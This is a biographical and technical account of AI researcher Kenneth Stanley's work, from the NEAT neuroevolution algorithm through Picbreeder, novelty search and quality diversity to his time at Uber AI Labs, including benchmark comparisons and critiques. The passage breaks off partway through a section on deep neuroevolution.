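# Kenneth Stanley: a career from the NEAT algorithm to open-endedness research

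## Doctoral work at Texas and the NEAT algorithm, to 2005

Kenneth O. Stanley is an American artificial intelligence researcher known for algorithms that imitate biological evolution. He was a professor of computer science at the University of Central Florida, co-founded the start-up Geometric Intelligence, led research teams at Uber AI Labs and OpenAI, co-founded the social network Maven, and now heads work on open-endedness at Lila Sciences. He developed his best-known algorithm, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), during his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin.

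NEAT evolves neural networks. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Input units take in measurements, output units give the network's response, and "hidden" units sit in between. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. In symbols, the output of unit j is yⱼ = σ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ), where xᵢ is the signal from unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from i to j, and σ is the squashing function. The pattern of connections is called the network's topology. Some networks have recurrent connections, which feed signals back into the network and so give it a memory.

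Engineers usually set the weights by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. A genetic algorithm doesn't need this calculation. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, each encoded as a list of numbers (its genome), tests them all, and lets the better ones reproduce. Offspring combine the genomes of two parents (crossover) and pick up small random changes (mutations). The objective, or fitness function, is the score used to choose which candidates to keep. Neuroevolution applies this procedure to neural networks. It suits tasks such as steering a robot, where an observer can tell how well a whole attempt went but not the right output at each moment.

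Biological evolution has no final goal, yet it keeps producing new and interesting things, a property researchers call open-endedness. This became the main theme of Stanley's later career, and it was already present in his doctoral dissertation. *Efficient Evolution of Neural Networks through Complexification* (Stanley, 2004) singled out problems that have no known final solution and in which strategies should keep growing more sophisticated.

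### The question of wiring

Stanley earned a Bachelor of Science in Engineering in computer science, with a minor in cognitive science, from the University of Pennsylvania in 1997 and moved to Texas the same year. He received a master's degree in 1999 and spent that summer at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, where he wrote his first large neuroevolution system. His doctoral supervisor, Risto Miikkulainen, had published on evolving neural networks since the early 1990s and co-wrote the main paper on NEAT. Stanley finished his doctorate in August 2004.

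Most neuroevolution systems of the time used fixed wiring. The experimenter chose the number of hidden units, connected each to every input and output, and let evolution adjust the weights. Frédéric Gruau and colleagues had argued in 1996 that evolving the wiring too would spare people the trial and error of choosing it themselves. Their method, Cellular Encoding, evolved small programs that grew a network by cell division, and it solved the hardest version of a standard control test. In 1999 Faustino Gomez and Miikkulainen solved the same test five times faster with fixed wiring. Their method, Enforced Subpopulations (ESP), bred a separate population for each hidden unit and restarted with a different random number of hidden units whenever it got stuck.

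The evidence Stanley inherited, some of it from his own supervisor, suggested that evolving a network's wiring gained nothing. A fully connected network can also, in principle, approximate any continuous function. In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) asked, "So why waste valuable effort permuting over different topologies?" Their answer was that every connection adds another weight to find, and so another dimension for evolution to search. If networks start tiny and grow only when growth helps, most of the search takes place in small spaces. Stanley called this gradual growth complexification, a term he took from biology.

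### How NEAT works

Every network in NEAT's first generation connects each input directly to each output and has no hidden units, so the networks differ only in their random weights. Earlier systems that evolved wiring had mostly begun with random topologies, so their networks carried units and connections whose usefulness had never been tested.

Networks then grow by two kinds of mutation. An add-connection mutation links two unconnected units and gives the link a random weight. An add-node mutation splits an existing connection with a new unit. NEAT disables the old connection, gives the connection into the new unit a weight of 1, and gives the connection out of it the old weight. The network therefore behaves almost as before, and the new unit can become useful as evolution continues.

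Growth makes crossover difficult. Even with fixed wiring, neuroevolution suffers from competing conventions, in which two genomes describe the same solution in different ways. Suppose that a network solves a task with three hidden units that do jobs A, B and C. The units can be in any order, so 3! = 6 genomes describe the same network, and with n hidden units there are n! equivalent orderings. If [A,B,C] is crossed with [C,B,A], and the offspring takes its first two units from the second parent and its last from the first, the result is [C,B,C]. The offspring has lost A, one of the three jobs that both parents could do. When the wiring also varies, the genomes differ in length, and the same position in two genomes may describe unrelated connections.

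Stanley and Miikkulainen dealt with this by recording the ancestry of genes instead of comparing structure. Whenever a mutation creates a new connection gene, NEAT assigns it an innovation number, the next value of a global counter, and every inherited copy of the gene keeps that number. Two genes with the same number come from the same ancestral gene, so they describe the same connection, though perhaps with different weights. If the same mutation happens twice in one generation, both new genes get the same number.

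The 2002 paper illustrates the alignment with two small genomes. Units 1 to 3 are inputs, unit 4 is the output, and units 5 and 6 are hidden. "2→5" is a connection from unit 2 to unit 5, and "off" marks a disabled gene.

| Innovation number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 1→4 | 2→4 (off) | 3→4 | 2→5 | 5→4 | – | – | 1→5 | – | – |
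| Parent 2 | 1→4 | 2→4 (off) | 3→4 | 2→5 | 5→4 (off) | 5→6 | 6→4 | – | 3→5 | 1→6 |

Genes 1 to 5 match, and the offspring takes each of them from one parent or the other at random. Genes 6, 7 and 8 are "disjoint": one parent lacks them, but their numbers fall within that parent's range. Genes 9 and 10 are "excess" because their numbers are higher than the last one in Parent 1. Disjoint and excess genes normally come from the fitter parent. In this example the parents are equally fit, so the offspring inherits these genes at random, and in the paper's drawing it has all ten genes. Because NEAT matches genes by number, it never has to analyse how the two networks are wired. But the numbers track a gene's origin, not its function, so if two lineages evolve the same useful unit in different generations, NEAT will treat the genes for it as unrelated.

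A further difficulty is that new structure usually lowers a network's score at first, since nothing has yet tuned the new weights. In open competition the altered network would die out within a generation or so. NEAT therefore sorts the population into species, and networks compete mainly inside their own. It measures how far apart two genomes are by

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W̄

where E is the number of excess genes, D the number of disjoint genes, N the number of genes in the larger genome, and W̄ the average difference in weight between matching genes. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ set how much each term counts, and N can be 1 when both genomes have fewer than 20 genes. A network joins the first species whose representative lies within a threshold δₜ of it, and founds a new species if there is none. In most of the experiments c₁ and c₂ were 1, c₃ was 0.4 and δₜ was 3. For the two parents in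 the table E is 2 and D is 3, so with N = 1 their distance is at least 5. Under those settings they would count as incompatible, and since the rate of mating between species was 0.001, a real run would hardly ever cross them.

The last component, fitness sharing, stops a successful species from crowding out the rest. NEAT divides each network's score by the number of networks in its species:

f′ᵢ = fᵢ / Σⱼ sh(δ(i,j))

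Here fᵢ is the raw score of network i, and sh is 1 when networks i and j lie within the threshold and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the members of the species. Each species then gets offspring in proportion to the total of its adjusted scores, which equals its average raw score. For example, a population of 150 might contain 145 networks of an old species that average 100 points and five networks with a new hidden unit that average 80. In the next generation the old species gets about 83 places and the new one about 67, which gives the new species more chances to improve despite its lower scores.

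### Balancing two poles

Stanley and Miikkulainen first checked that NEAT grows hidden units when a task requires them. A network needs at least one hidden unit to compute the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. NEAT solved XOR in all 100 runs, taking 4,755 network evaluations and using 2.35 hidden units on average.

The main test was the control problem on which Cellular Encoding and ESP had been compared. A cart on a short track has two poles hinged to it, one a metre long and the other ten centimetres. The network must push the cart back and forth so that neither pole falls for 100,000 time steps, about half an hour of simulated time. In the easier version, where the network receives the positions and velocities of the cart and poles, NEAT needed 3,600 evaluations on average and ESP 3,800, which was not a significant difference. The NEAT solutions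 had zero to four hidden units, while the fixed-wiring methods used ten.

In the harder version, the network gets no velocities and has to infer them through recurrent connections. NEAT took 33,184 evaluations, about five times fewer than ESP's 169,466 and 25 times fewer than Cellular Encoding's 840,000. The factor of 25 is rough because the Cellular Encoding figure comes from a single run. NEAT needed fewer evaluations than ESP because it never had to restart, whereas ESP restarted about four times per solution. Without the restarts, the two methods ran at similar rates. One of NEAT's solutions used a single hidden unit with a connection to itself to detect whether the poles were falling towards or away from each other.

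Stanley and Miikkulainen removed parts of NEAT one at a time and repeated the easier task to find out which parts mattered. In their paper, they averaged only the successful runs. In his dissertation, Stanley also included the extra computation needed to restart after failures, which makes some of the gaps between full NEAT and the reduced versions far wider.

| Version of NEAT | Evaluations, successful runs only | Evaluations, including restarts | Failure rate |
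|---|---|---|---|
| No growth (ten fixed hidden units) | 30,239 | 630,239 | 80% |
| No species (random starting wiring) | 25,600 | 75,600 | 25% |
| Random starting wiring | 23,033 | 30,927 | 5% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 5,557 | 0 |
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 3,600 | 0 |

By this measure, growth from a small start matters most, and crossover, the problem innovation numbers were meant to solve, matters least. ESP also kept its wiring fixed and solved the same task in 3,800 evaluations, so the first row shows that NEAT performs poorly without growth but is weak evidence against fixed wiring in general.

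### Does evolving the wiring pay?

Stanley himself was the first to qualify this result. In his dissertation he compared NEAT with newer results for ESP, in which Gomez had started the method with a suitable number of hidden units. On the harder task ESP now needed 26,342 evaluations and NEAT 24,543, a difference that was not significant. NEAT's fivefold lead in 2002 had been over ESP runs in which the network size had to be guessed. That advantage matters on a new problem, but it disappears once the right size is known.

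Four years later, a method with fixed wiring outperformed NEAT. *Accelerated Neural Evolution through Cooperatively Coevolved Synapses* (Gomez, Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen, 2008) presented CoSyNE, which evolves a separate population for each weight. Miikkulainen had also co-authored the case for NEAT, and this paper reported one of the strongest results against it. On the harder task, CoSyNE needed 3,416 evaluations. CMA-ES, which learns from past mutations which directions of change improve results, needed 6,061, and NEAT needed 6,929. Gomez and colleagues did not rerun NEAT but took its figure from Stanley's dissertation, where he had cut the population to 16 networks. On the much easier task of balancing one pole, NEAT took 743 evaluations, while random guessing of weights took 199. Gomez and colleagues attributed this to the effort NEAT spends exploring wirings that a simple task does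 not need.

These counts favor methods with fixed wiring, because only NEAT's total includes the search for wiring. CoSyNE's experimenters chose to give it one hidden unit. The CMA-ES figure is the lowest in a range that Stanley gives as 6,061 to 25,254, depending on the wiring and settings the experimenter picked.

Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi later published a broader comparison, *Maximizing adaptive power in neuroevolution* (PLOS ONE, 2018). They tested six methods, two of them their own, and concluded that NEAT was "not really competitive" with the best. On the classic task without velocities, NEAT came last with 7,743 evaluations, against 395 for xNES, a relative of CMA-ES. The best xNES networks had no hidden units, which suggests that this benchmark is a poor test of the benefits of evolving a network's wiring.

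The results on the harder variants are more damaging to NEAT. Pagliuca and colleagues scored each network from eight starting positions, with 1 as a perfect score, and in one variant delayed its sensors by a fiftieth of a second. On the delayed task with fixed starting positions, xNES reached 0.943 and NEAT 0.292. In 1,000 fresh trials, the NEAT networks never kept the poles up to the end. NEAT's one good result was reaching a score of 0.9 faster than xNES on the variant without delay.

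Pagliuca and colleagues acknowledged that they had varied only some of NEAT's many settings and that other values could "clearly" have served it better. They also let one of their own methods evolve its wiring, and it did about as well as the best fixed-wiring methods. They concluded that the value of evolving the wiring "still represents an open question". The pole-balancing results suggest only that NEAT finds a workable network size without help, but takes longer to solve the task than a well-chosen fixed design.

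### An arms race, Go, cars and a video game

Stanley's case for NEAT rested partly on its speed on a benchmark, but he wrote that its main promise lay in finding solutions that other methods could not reach. The dissertation's largest experiment tested this in a setting without a fixed objective. Two simulated robots share a room with some food. Moving uses energy, eating restores it, and when the robots collide the one with more energy wins. A network's fitness is the number of duels it wins against opponents that are also evolving. Ideally this leads to an arms race, in which each side's progress forces the other to improve. In practice, strategies in such contests often replace one another in cycles, with none getting better overall.

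To distinguish progress from a return to earlier strategies, Stanley counted a new champion as "dominant" only if it beat every earlier dominant champion over 288 games. Each of thirteen 500-generation runs produced about 15 dominant champions. The average number of connections in their networks tripled over the runs, and the average number of hidden units rose from zero to almost six. In control runs with random winners, the population kept both very simple and very complex networks, so the champions' networks did not become more complex automatically. One late strategy was to sit still while the rival chased a distant piece of food, even though this left the waiting player with less energy. That player then took the last piece, which was closer, and so had more energy when the two met.

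Stanley then tested the best networks from other kinds of evolution against these ranked champions. On average, the best NEAT networks could beat 91.4% of the champions in another NEAT run's ranking, compared with 40.4% for networks with ten fixed hidden units and 80.3% for those with five. Runs that started with the exact wiring of the best NEAT network and evolved only the weights reached 82.4%, which suggests that how a network grows matters as well as its final wiring. This is the dissertation's best evidence for complexification, but its weakness is that the fixed-wiring runs used NEAT with growth switched off, not a specialised rival such as ESP. Progress also slowed during the runs, with the last dominant strategy appearing, on average, around generation 354 of 500.

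Stanley then applied NEAT to the board game Go, evolving networks that moved a "roving eye" across the board and chose a move without ever receiving the whole position as input. They beat Gnugo, the leading public-domain program of the time, on a 7×7 board; the full game uses 19×19. In a racing simulator, he also evolved networks that predicted a crash from the driver's recent behaviour and gave a warning. Toyota was among the funders of this research.

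The third was a video game, NERO (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives), built at Texas with a team of mostly volunteer programmers and artists. Ordinary NEAT replaces a whole generation at once, which would look odd to someone watching a battlefield. Stanley's real-time version, rtNEAT, removes the worst-performing agent at regular intervals and replaces it with an offspring of a well-performing species, so the population improves during play. The player sets up exercises for a squad of robots in a training mode and then sends them into battle. In one sequence, the robots learn to reach a flag by the shorter of two hallways. A human player starts shooting them there, and they learn to take the longer one, behind a wall. Separate species are also useful here because the player can change what counts as success at any moment, and a kind of network that is losing now may do well in the next exercise.

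At the 2002 Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference (GECCO), Stanley's work on NEAT earned him the prize for the best paper on genetic algorithms. By 2004 he was thanking a community of outside users who had shared their own work on the method. He later built on NEAT in the picture-breeding website Picbreeder and in HyperNEAT, a version for much larger networks. In 2017 the International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL) named the 2002 NEAT paper the outstanding paper of the decade 2002 to 2012.

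## Professor at Central Florida: Picbreeder, novelty search and the book, 2006 to 2015

Stanley joined the computer science faculty of the University of Central Florida (UCF) in 2006. He probably started as an assistant professor, since UCF's *Gift to Computer Scientist Inspires Open-Ended Discovery* still listed him as an associate professor in 2014. At UCF he set up the Evolutionary Complexity Research Group, or EPlex, to study which properties of natural evolution let it produce things as complex as the human brain. Students he worked with in these years included Joel Lehman, who developed novelty search with him and co-wrote the 2015 book; David D'Ambrosio, who worked on HyperNEAT and Picbreeder; and Jimmy Secretan, who was lead author of the main Picbreeder paper and later joined Stanley at Maven.

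### Networks that draw, and networks that wire other networks

At Texas, Stanley had used NEAT mostly to evolve networks that control something, such as a cart or a robot. At UCF he also used it to evolve networks that draw. To make a picture with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a program feeds in the position (x, y) of one pixel and its distance d from the centre of the image. The network returns a colour for that pixel, and the program repeats this for every pixel:

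(hue, saturation, brightness) = f(x, y, d)

The units of an ordinary network usually all apply the same squashing function. Each unit of a CPPN can apply a different function, such as a sine, a cosine or a Gaussian (a bell curve), and each function produces its own kind of regularity. A Gaussian of x has the same value at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, so the left and right halves of the picture mirror each other. A sine of x produces stripes, and adding x to the sine makes them steadily brighter across the image. A few units can therefore describe a symmetrical face without storing each half separately. Because f has a value at every point, a program can draw the same picture at any resolution.

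HyperNEAT, which Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Jason Gauci described in 2009, applies this idea to the wiring of large neural networks. The experimenter places the neurons at points on a plane. For each pair of neurons, the CPPN takes in both positions and returns the weight of the connection between them:

w = f(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

HyperNEAT leaves out a connection if the CPPN's output for it is close to zero. A CPPN that computes a Gaussian of x₁ − x₂, for example, strongly connects neurons with similar horizontal positions and barely connects distant ones. The same small CPPN can supply the weights for two sheets of 10 × 10 neurons, which have 10,000 possible connections between them, or two sheets of 50 × 50, which have 6.25 million. Ordinary NEAT would need a separate gene for each connection. But HyperNEAT requires the experimenter to place the neurons so that their positions are relevant to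 the task.

### Picbreeder and the alien face

Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures drawn by CPPNs, opened on 1 August 2007. The National Science Foundation had rejected Stanley's application to fund it because its objective wasn't clear, according to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*. The site showed each user 15 images. The user picked one or more as parents, and NEAT made the next 15 by mutating the parents' networks and, if there were several, crossing them. Users could publish images they liked, and anyone else could then "branch" a published image to start a new line of breeding from it.

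Branching solved the problem of user fatigue in earlier picture-breeding programs, where one person usually tired after 10 to 20 generations, too few to produce much. Pooling votes was slow, and the Living Image Project, which used the same kind of network, got through only 25 generations in 14 months. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) reported in *Picbreeder* that users had published more than 7,500 images by August 2010. Sessions averaged 20 generations, but the average published image had 151 generations behind it because it built on about ten earlier sessions. Most of the top-rated images had parents that were not top-rated, which gave the site a reason to keep everything.

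Picbreeder never attracted the large community its designers wanted. Most visitors only browsed, and one user published about a third of all the images. Secretan and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.09) between an image's rating and the number of generations of breeding behind it.

A discovery Stanley made on Picbreeder shaped the rest of his career. He told the story in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, a talk from around 2014. He started breeding from another user's image of an alien face, hoping to get more alien faces. After some generations, the round eyes moved down the image and began to look like wheels, and he eventually bred a sports car. If he had been looking for a car, he would never have picked the alien, because it looked nothing like one. He also depended on a user with different tastes, because he would not have bred the alien himself.

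He then traced the ancestry of other striking images, including a skull, a teapot and a penguin, and found that nearly all of them descended from pictures of something else. Stanley calls such intermediate results stepping stones. If stepping stones rarely resemble what they lead to, a search that keeps only the candidates closest to its goal will discard the ones that lead there. This is a case of deception, in which steps that raise the score lead away from the solution.

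The lineages are suggestive, but they only record how successful images came about. They don't show what would have happened if someone had aimed at a skull from the start.

### Breeding the same pictures on purpose

Woolley and Stanley ran that comparison in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011). They tried to evolve six Picbreeder images again with NEAT, using the site's own software. A program replaced the human user and scored each candidate by how closely its pixels and the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels matched those of the target. They did 20 runs per target, each of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 images per generation instead of 15.

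| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that succeeded (of 20) | Average generations when successful | Connections: original / re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 / 23 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 / 26 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 / 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 / – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 / – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 / – |

Woolley and Stanley tested whether the scoring explained the failures by giving NEAT the correct wiring for the simplest image and letting it evolve only the weights, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They also argued that a more accurate comparison of images would make things worse, because it would more firmly reject the early ancestors of the eye, which look nothing like an eye. Even the successful runs produced bloated networks, which Woolley and Stanley attributed to the objective rewarding small local repairs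 over a good overall structure. Stanley returned to this theme in 2025, when he compared Picbreeder's networks with trained ones.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one Woolley and Stanley drew. They chose the targets after users had found them, and a search without a goal would almost certainly miss that particular skull too. They conceded that even a person would find it "virtually impossible" to breed the skull again from scratch. But they replied that Picbreeder's real achievement is a steady supply of interesting images, and that researchers should judge evolutionary algorithms by that instead of by whether they can repeat one result. This is a reasonable standard for an exploratory system, but it changes the question. Having a target also doesn't by itself prevent success, since gradient descent can reproduce such images well if someone sets the network's wiring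 beforehand.

That last point comes from *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), in which Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with vision-language models, AI systems that take in pictures as well as text. In each session, a model either branched from one of 100 sampled images or started afresh, bred images for 20 generations, and published the result with a title. The team gave the models no goal beyond a description of the site. They had first let the models decide when to publish, but the models stopped too early. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions, and the team repeated it six times.

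They scored each collection in several ways. "Object recall" measures how well the images match the names of 1,824 everyday things. "Visual coverage" measures how widely the images differ in appearance, and "semantic coverage" measures how widely their captions, written by another model, differ.

| Who chose the images | Object recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
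| Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard set-up | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Original human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

In the standard set-up, the model produced recognisable things but hardly more variety than chance, and it published dozens of near-copies of the same fox and fishbone shapes. Giving it a different personality in each session, drawn from a pool of 1,000 short descriptions, brought the scores close to the human ones. These scores overstate its performance, because 10 to 20 per cent of that collection was noisy grey patterns that the captioning model seems to have mislabelled. Human users also moved between less similar images. One of their cars descended from a face by way of an eye and a frog, while a model's car came from a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

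The results may not carry over to other models, and newer models don't necessarily do better, since Gemini 3 Pro did worse than 2.5. But the results complicate Stanley's account of why Picbreeder worked, because neither version of the site had an overall goal and only one produced many surprises. The tastes of the people choosing, and how those tastes differ, seem to matter as much as the lack of an objective.

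### Novelty search

If closeness to the goal is a poor guide, a computer needs another way to recognise a stepping stone. Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty: anything that behaves differently from what came before might lead somewhere. Novelty search, which they introduced in 2008 and described in full in *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), leaves NEAT as it is but replaces the fitness score. A candidate's novelty is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours found so far:

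ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1 to k

Here x is the new behaviour, μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour, and dist is a measure of difference that the experimenter chooses. The neighbours come from the current population and a permanent archive of behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared.

Suppose k is 3, a robot's behaviour is the place where it stops in a corridor, and earlier robots stopped at 1, 2, 3 and 9 metres. A new robot that stops at 2.5 metres is 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 metres from its three nearest neighbours, so its score, the average of those distances, is 0.83. One that stops at 6 metres is 3, 3 and 4 metres from its nearest neighbours and scores 3.33. The second robot is far more likely to reproduce, wherever the exit is. Once it is in the archive, another robot that stops at 6 metres scores only 2, which pushes the search towards other stopping places.

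Novelty search does less than try every possible network, because many different networks produce the same behaviour and the search rewards only new behaviour. NEAT also starts with small networks, so simple behaviours tend to come first. Once the search has found the simple ways for a two-legged robot to fall over, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in two mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. The objective-based version rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, while novelty search rewarded them for finishing somewhere new. A third version selected parents at random. In the walking task, a two-legged robot had 15 simulated seconds to get as far as it could. Its network received only two signals, indicating whether each foot was touching the ground.

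| Task | Novelty search | Objective | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two walls removed, runs solved | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |
| Walking, average distance over 50 runs | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | – |
| Walking, best distance | 13.7 m | 6.8 m | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations as objective-based search. On the hard maze, objective-based search did no better than picking parents at random, even though NEAT divides the population into species to keep it diverse. The walking result is weaker. Novelty search's walkers went only a little over a metre farther on average, and their distances varied widely, but its best walker went twice as far as the best from objective-based search. Novelty search also found smaller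 networks, averaging 88 connections in the walking task compared with 273 for objective-based search.

Other researchers soon confirmed the maze result. Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the experiment in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm and found that rewarding novelty alone solved the maze fastest, while rewarding novelty and fitness together gave more precise solutions.

### What counts as different?

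Novelty search has no goal, but its designer still has to choose how to measure behaviour, and that choice can build in a lot of knowledge about the task. In the maze experiments, a robot's behaviour was defined as its final position, and the task was to reach a particular position. A measure of the robot's speed, for example, would have helped the search much less.

Lehman and Stanley tried several ways of describing a robot's behaviour on the hard maze. The search worked about as well when they recorded the robot's position 200 times during a run, even though this creates an enormous space of possible behaviours. It also worked when they divided the maze into a grid of 16 squares and treated all positions in a square as the same, though it took about three times as long. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, because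 this treats robots in very different places as identical if they are equally far from the goal.

The worst failure came from removing two outer walls. Robots could then wander into empty space and always finish somewhere new without learning anything about mazes, and only five runs in 100 succeeded. This suggests that the search gets lost when novelty is easy to find and unrelated to the task, not simply because the space of behaviours is large. Searching with an objective did no better here, but the result limits the claim that novelty can replace an objective.

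One remedy is to require every candidate to meet a minimum standard before its novelty counts. A more influential remedy, which became known as quality diversity, is to collect many different solutions and keep the best of each kind. Lehman and Stanley's version rewards a candidate for being new and for outperforming the candidates most similar to it. Quanta Magazine compared this to nature, where worms don't compete with whales. MAP-Elites, a later method by Mouret and Jeff Clune, divides the possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best solution found for each cell. A quality-diversity method gave a six-legged robot a stock of different ways to walk, which helped it adapt its gait after losing a leg.

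Quality diversity addresses the criticism that novelty search doesn't reward good performance. It uses an objective again, but only to compare similar candidates, so a poor solution of an unusual kind can survive. The experimenter still has to decide which differences matter, which is the other difficulty with novelty search.

### *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*

Lehman and Stanley extended these ideas to science, business and everyday life in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned: The Myth of the Objective* (2015). They argue that great achievements depend on stepping stones that don't resemble them. Stanley's example for Quanta Magazine was the vacuum tube: if a time traveller had persuaded its developers to work on laptops instead, we would have neither. Objectives work well for modest goals, where the next step usually looks like progress. But the more ambitious the goal, the less useful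 its apparent distance is for choosing a direction, as Lehman and Stanley had argued earlier in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*. They conclude that nobody can plan a route to the most ambitious goals, and that people do better to follow what is new and interesting and build on what they find. In their view, society gains from letting people go in different directions, so research funders should back interesting work that has no clear destination.

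The science foundation had turned down Picbreeder, but by 2014 a private donor, the psychiatrist Charles Bailey, had given more than $250,000 to Stanley's research with few conditions, UCF reported. The mathematician Reuben Hersh reviewed the book warmly in the *Journal of Humanistic Mathematics* and recommended it to anyone who would rather do what is interesting than optimise a metric.

The most serious practical objection is that most people who begin a search have a particular problem to solve. Quanta Magazine pointed out that following what is interesting might get them there but could also lead them astray first. The maze without outer walls is a small example, and real problems rarely have such limits. The argument is also hard to test outside a simulation. Nobody can tell in advance which goals are too ambitious to plan for, so its defenders can always say afterward that a planned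 success had a modest goal. Histories of discovery also tend to leave out the people who followed their curiosity and found nothing.

The experiments are good evidence that measuring progress towards a distant goal can mislead, and that results with no obvious use are worth keeping. They don't show that ambitious projects in general should give up their goals. Lehman and Stanley themselves warned in 2011 against concluding that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective, which is a much more cautious position than the book's title suggests.

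### A video game and university honours

At EPlex, Erin Hastings led the development of *Galactic Arms Race* (2010), a space shooter in which a variant of NEAT generates new weapons based on the ones players have preferred. The game was one of 12 finalists chosen from 250 entries in the 2010 Indie Game Challenge.

By 2014 Stanley had won ten best-paper awards at international conferences, the first for NEAT in 2002. UCF also lists awards for his teaching in 2011 and his research in 2012, and a Dean's Research Professorship in 2013. In 2017 he became the university's Charles Millican Professor of computer science.

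## Geometric Intelligence, Uber AI Labs and OpenAI, to 2022

While still a professor at UCF, Stanley co-founded a research start-up, Geometric Intelligence, with Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University; Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine-learning professor at Cambridge; and Doug Bemis, a neurolinguist who had worked at several start-ups. UCF (2017) dated the founding to 2015 in an interview with Stanley, but Open to Debate's *Gary Marcus* gives the date as 2014. In December 2016, Marinova (2016), in *Uber Just Bought a Startup You've Never Heard Of*, and Metz (2016), in *Uber Buys a Mysterious Startup to Make Itself an AI Company*, both reported that the company was two years old, which fits better with 2014.

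Marcus wanted to combine fields that rarely worked together. Stanley told UCF that most machine-learning researchers were converging on similar questions about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. He said the founders hoped to pursue other directions.

The ride-hailing company Uber announced on 5 December 2016 that it had bought Geometric Intelligence for an undisclosed price. The start-up had 15 staff and had reportedly never published research or offered a product, according to Marinova. It became Uber AI Labs, with Marcus as director. The following March, Uber made Ghahramani its chief scientist and put him in charge of the lab (Marinova, 2017, *Uber Just Promoted This Machine Learning Expert to Its Chief Scientist Role*).

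Stanley became head of Core AI research at the lab and kept his professorship, according to the Orlando Science Center. In 2017 he was working at Uber's San Francisco headquarters while supervising doctoral students in Florida. Joel Lehman also joined him at Uber. Jeff Clune, the co-inventor of MAP-Elites, came with the start-up and stayed until 2019. Stanley called dispatching Uber's cars a "massive machine learning problem", but his best-known papers from these years are about video games and simulated walkers.

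### Open-endedness as a grand challenge

A year after the sale, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) argued in *Open-endedness* that building an open-ended algorithm deserves the same standing as curing cancer or building AI. Lisa Soros had earlier worked with Stanley on the conditions such an algorithm would need.

Stanley and his colleagues observed that life on Earth resembles a single run of an algorithm that has kept inventing for billions of years. A machine-learning program, by contrast, stops being useful once it has solved its problem or got stuck. They argued that evolution is worth imitating because it invented all of nature, which no program has come close to matching, and that critics miss this when they dismiss evolutionary algorithms, as they often do, as poor optimisers.

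They included their own methods in this judgement. Novelty search and quality diversity stop producing anything interesting within days, because a maze has only so many places to go and a robot only so many sensible ways to walk. A fully open-ended system would have to invent new problems as well as new solutions. Trees, for example, were a solution to the problem of survival, and their leaves then made the giraffe's way of life possible.

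Soros and Stanley had proposed four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution in 2014. Individuals must meet some non-trivial minimum standard before they reproduce. New individuals must create new ways of meeting that standard. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world. There must be no limit in principle to how large and complex they can become. Stanley later relaxed the third condition, saying that a system with enough computing power could instead let every individual interact with all the others.

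The essay presents open-endedness as a possible route to human-level AI, since evolution produced human intelligence, and as a goal with its own uses in design, music and games. But open-endedness is hard to measure. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed a set of statistics for detecting open-ended evolution, and a simulated world called Geb passed the most demanding test. Yet people watching such worlds saw little beyond creatures learning to chase one another or grow faster. Stanley and his colleagues concluded that judgements of open-endedness may be partly subjective. They still called the goal "eminently achievable", because a creative process may be simpler to program than the things it creates. That argument is plausible but unproven, and they acknowledged that nobody yet agreed on the conditions necessary for open-endedness.

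### A simple genetic algorithm for large networks

Many researchers also assumed that a simple genetic algorithm could not train networks with millions of weights. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017), a paper by the Uber group, tested this with networks of more than four million weights that played Atari games from screen pixels.

Their algorithm was much simpler than NEAT. It kept the wiring fixed, used no crossover, and had a population of about 1,000 networks. In each generation it selected the highest-scoring networks as parents and made offspring by adding random noise to all of a parent's weights:

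θ′ = θ + σε

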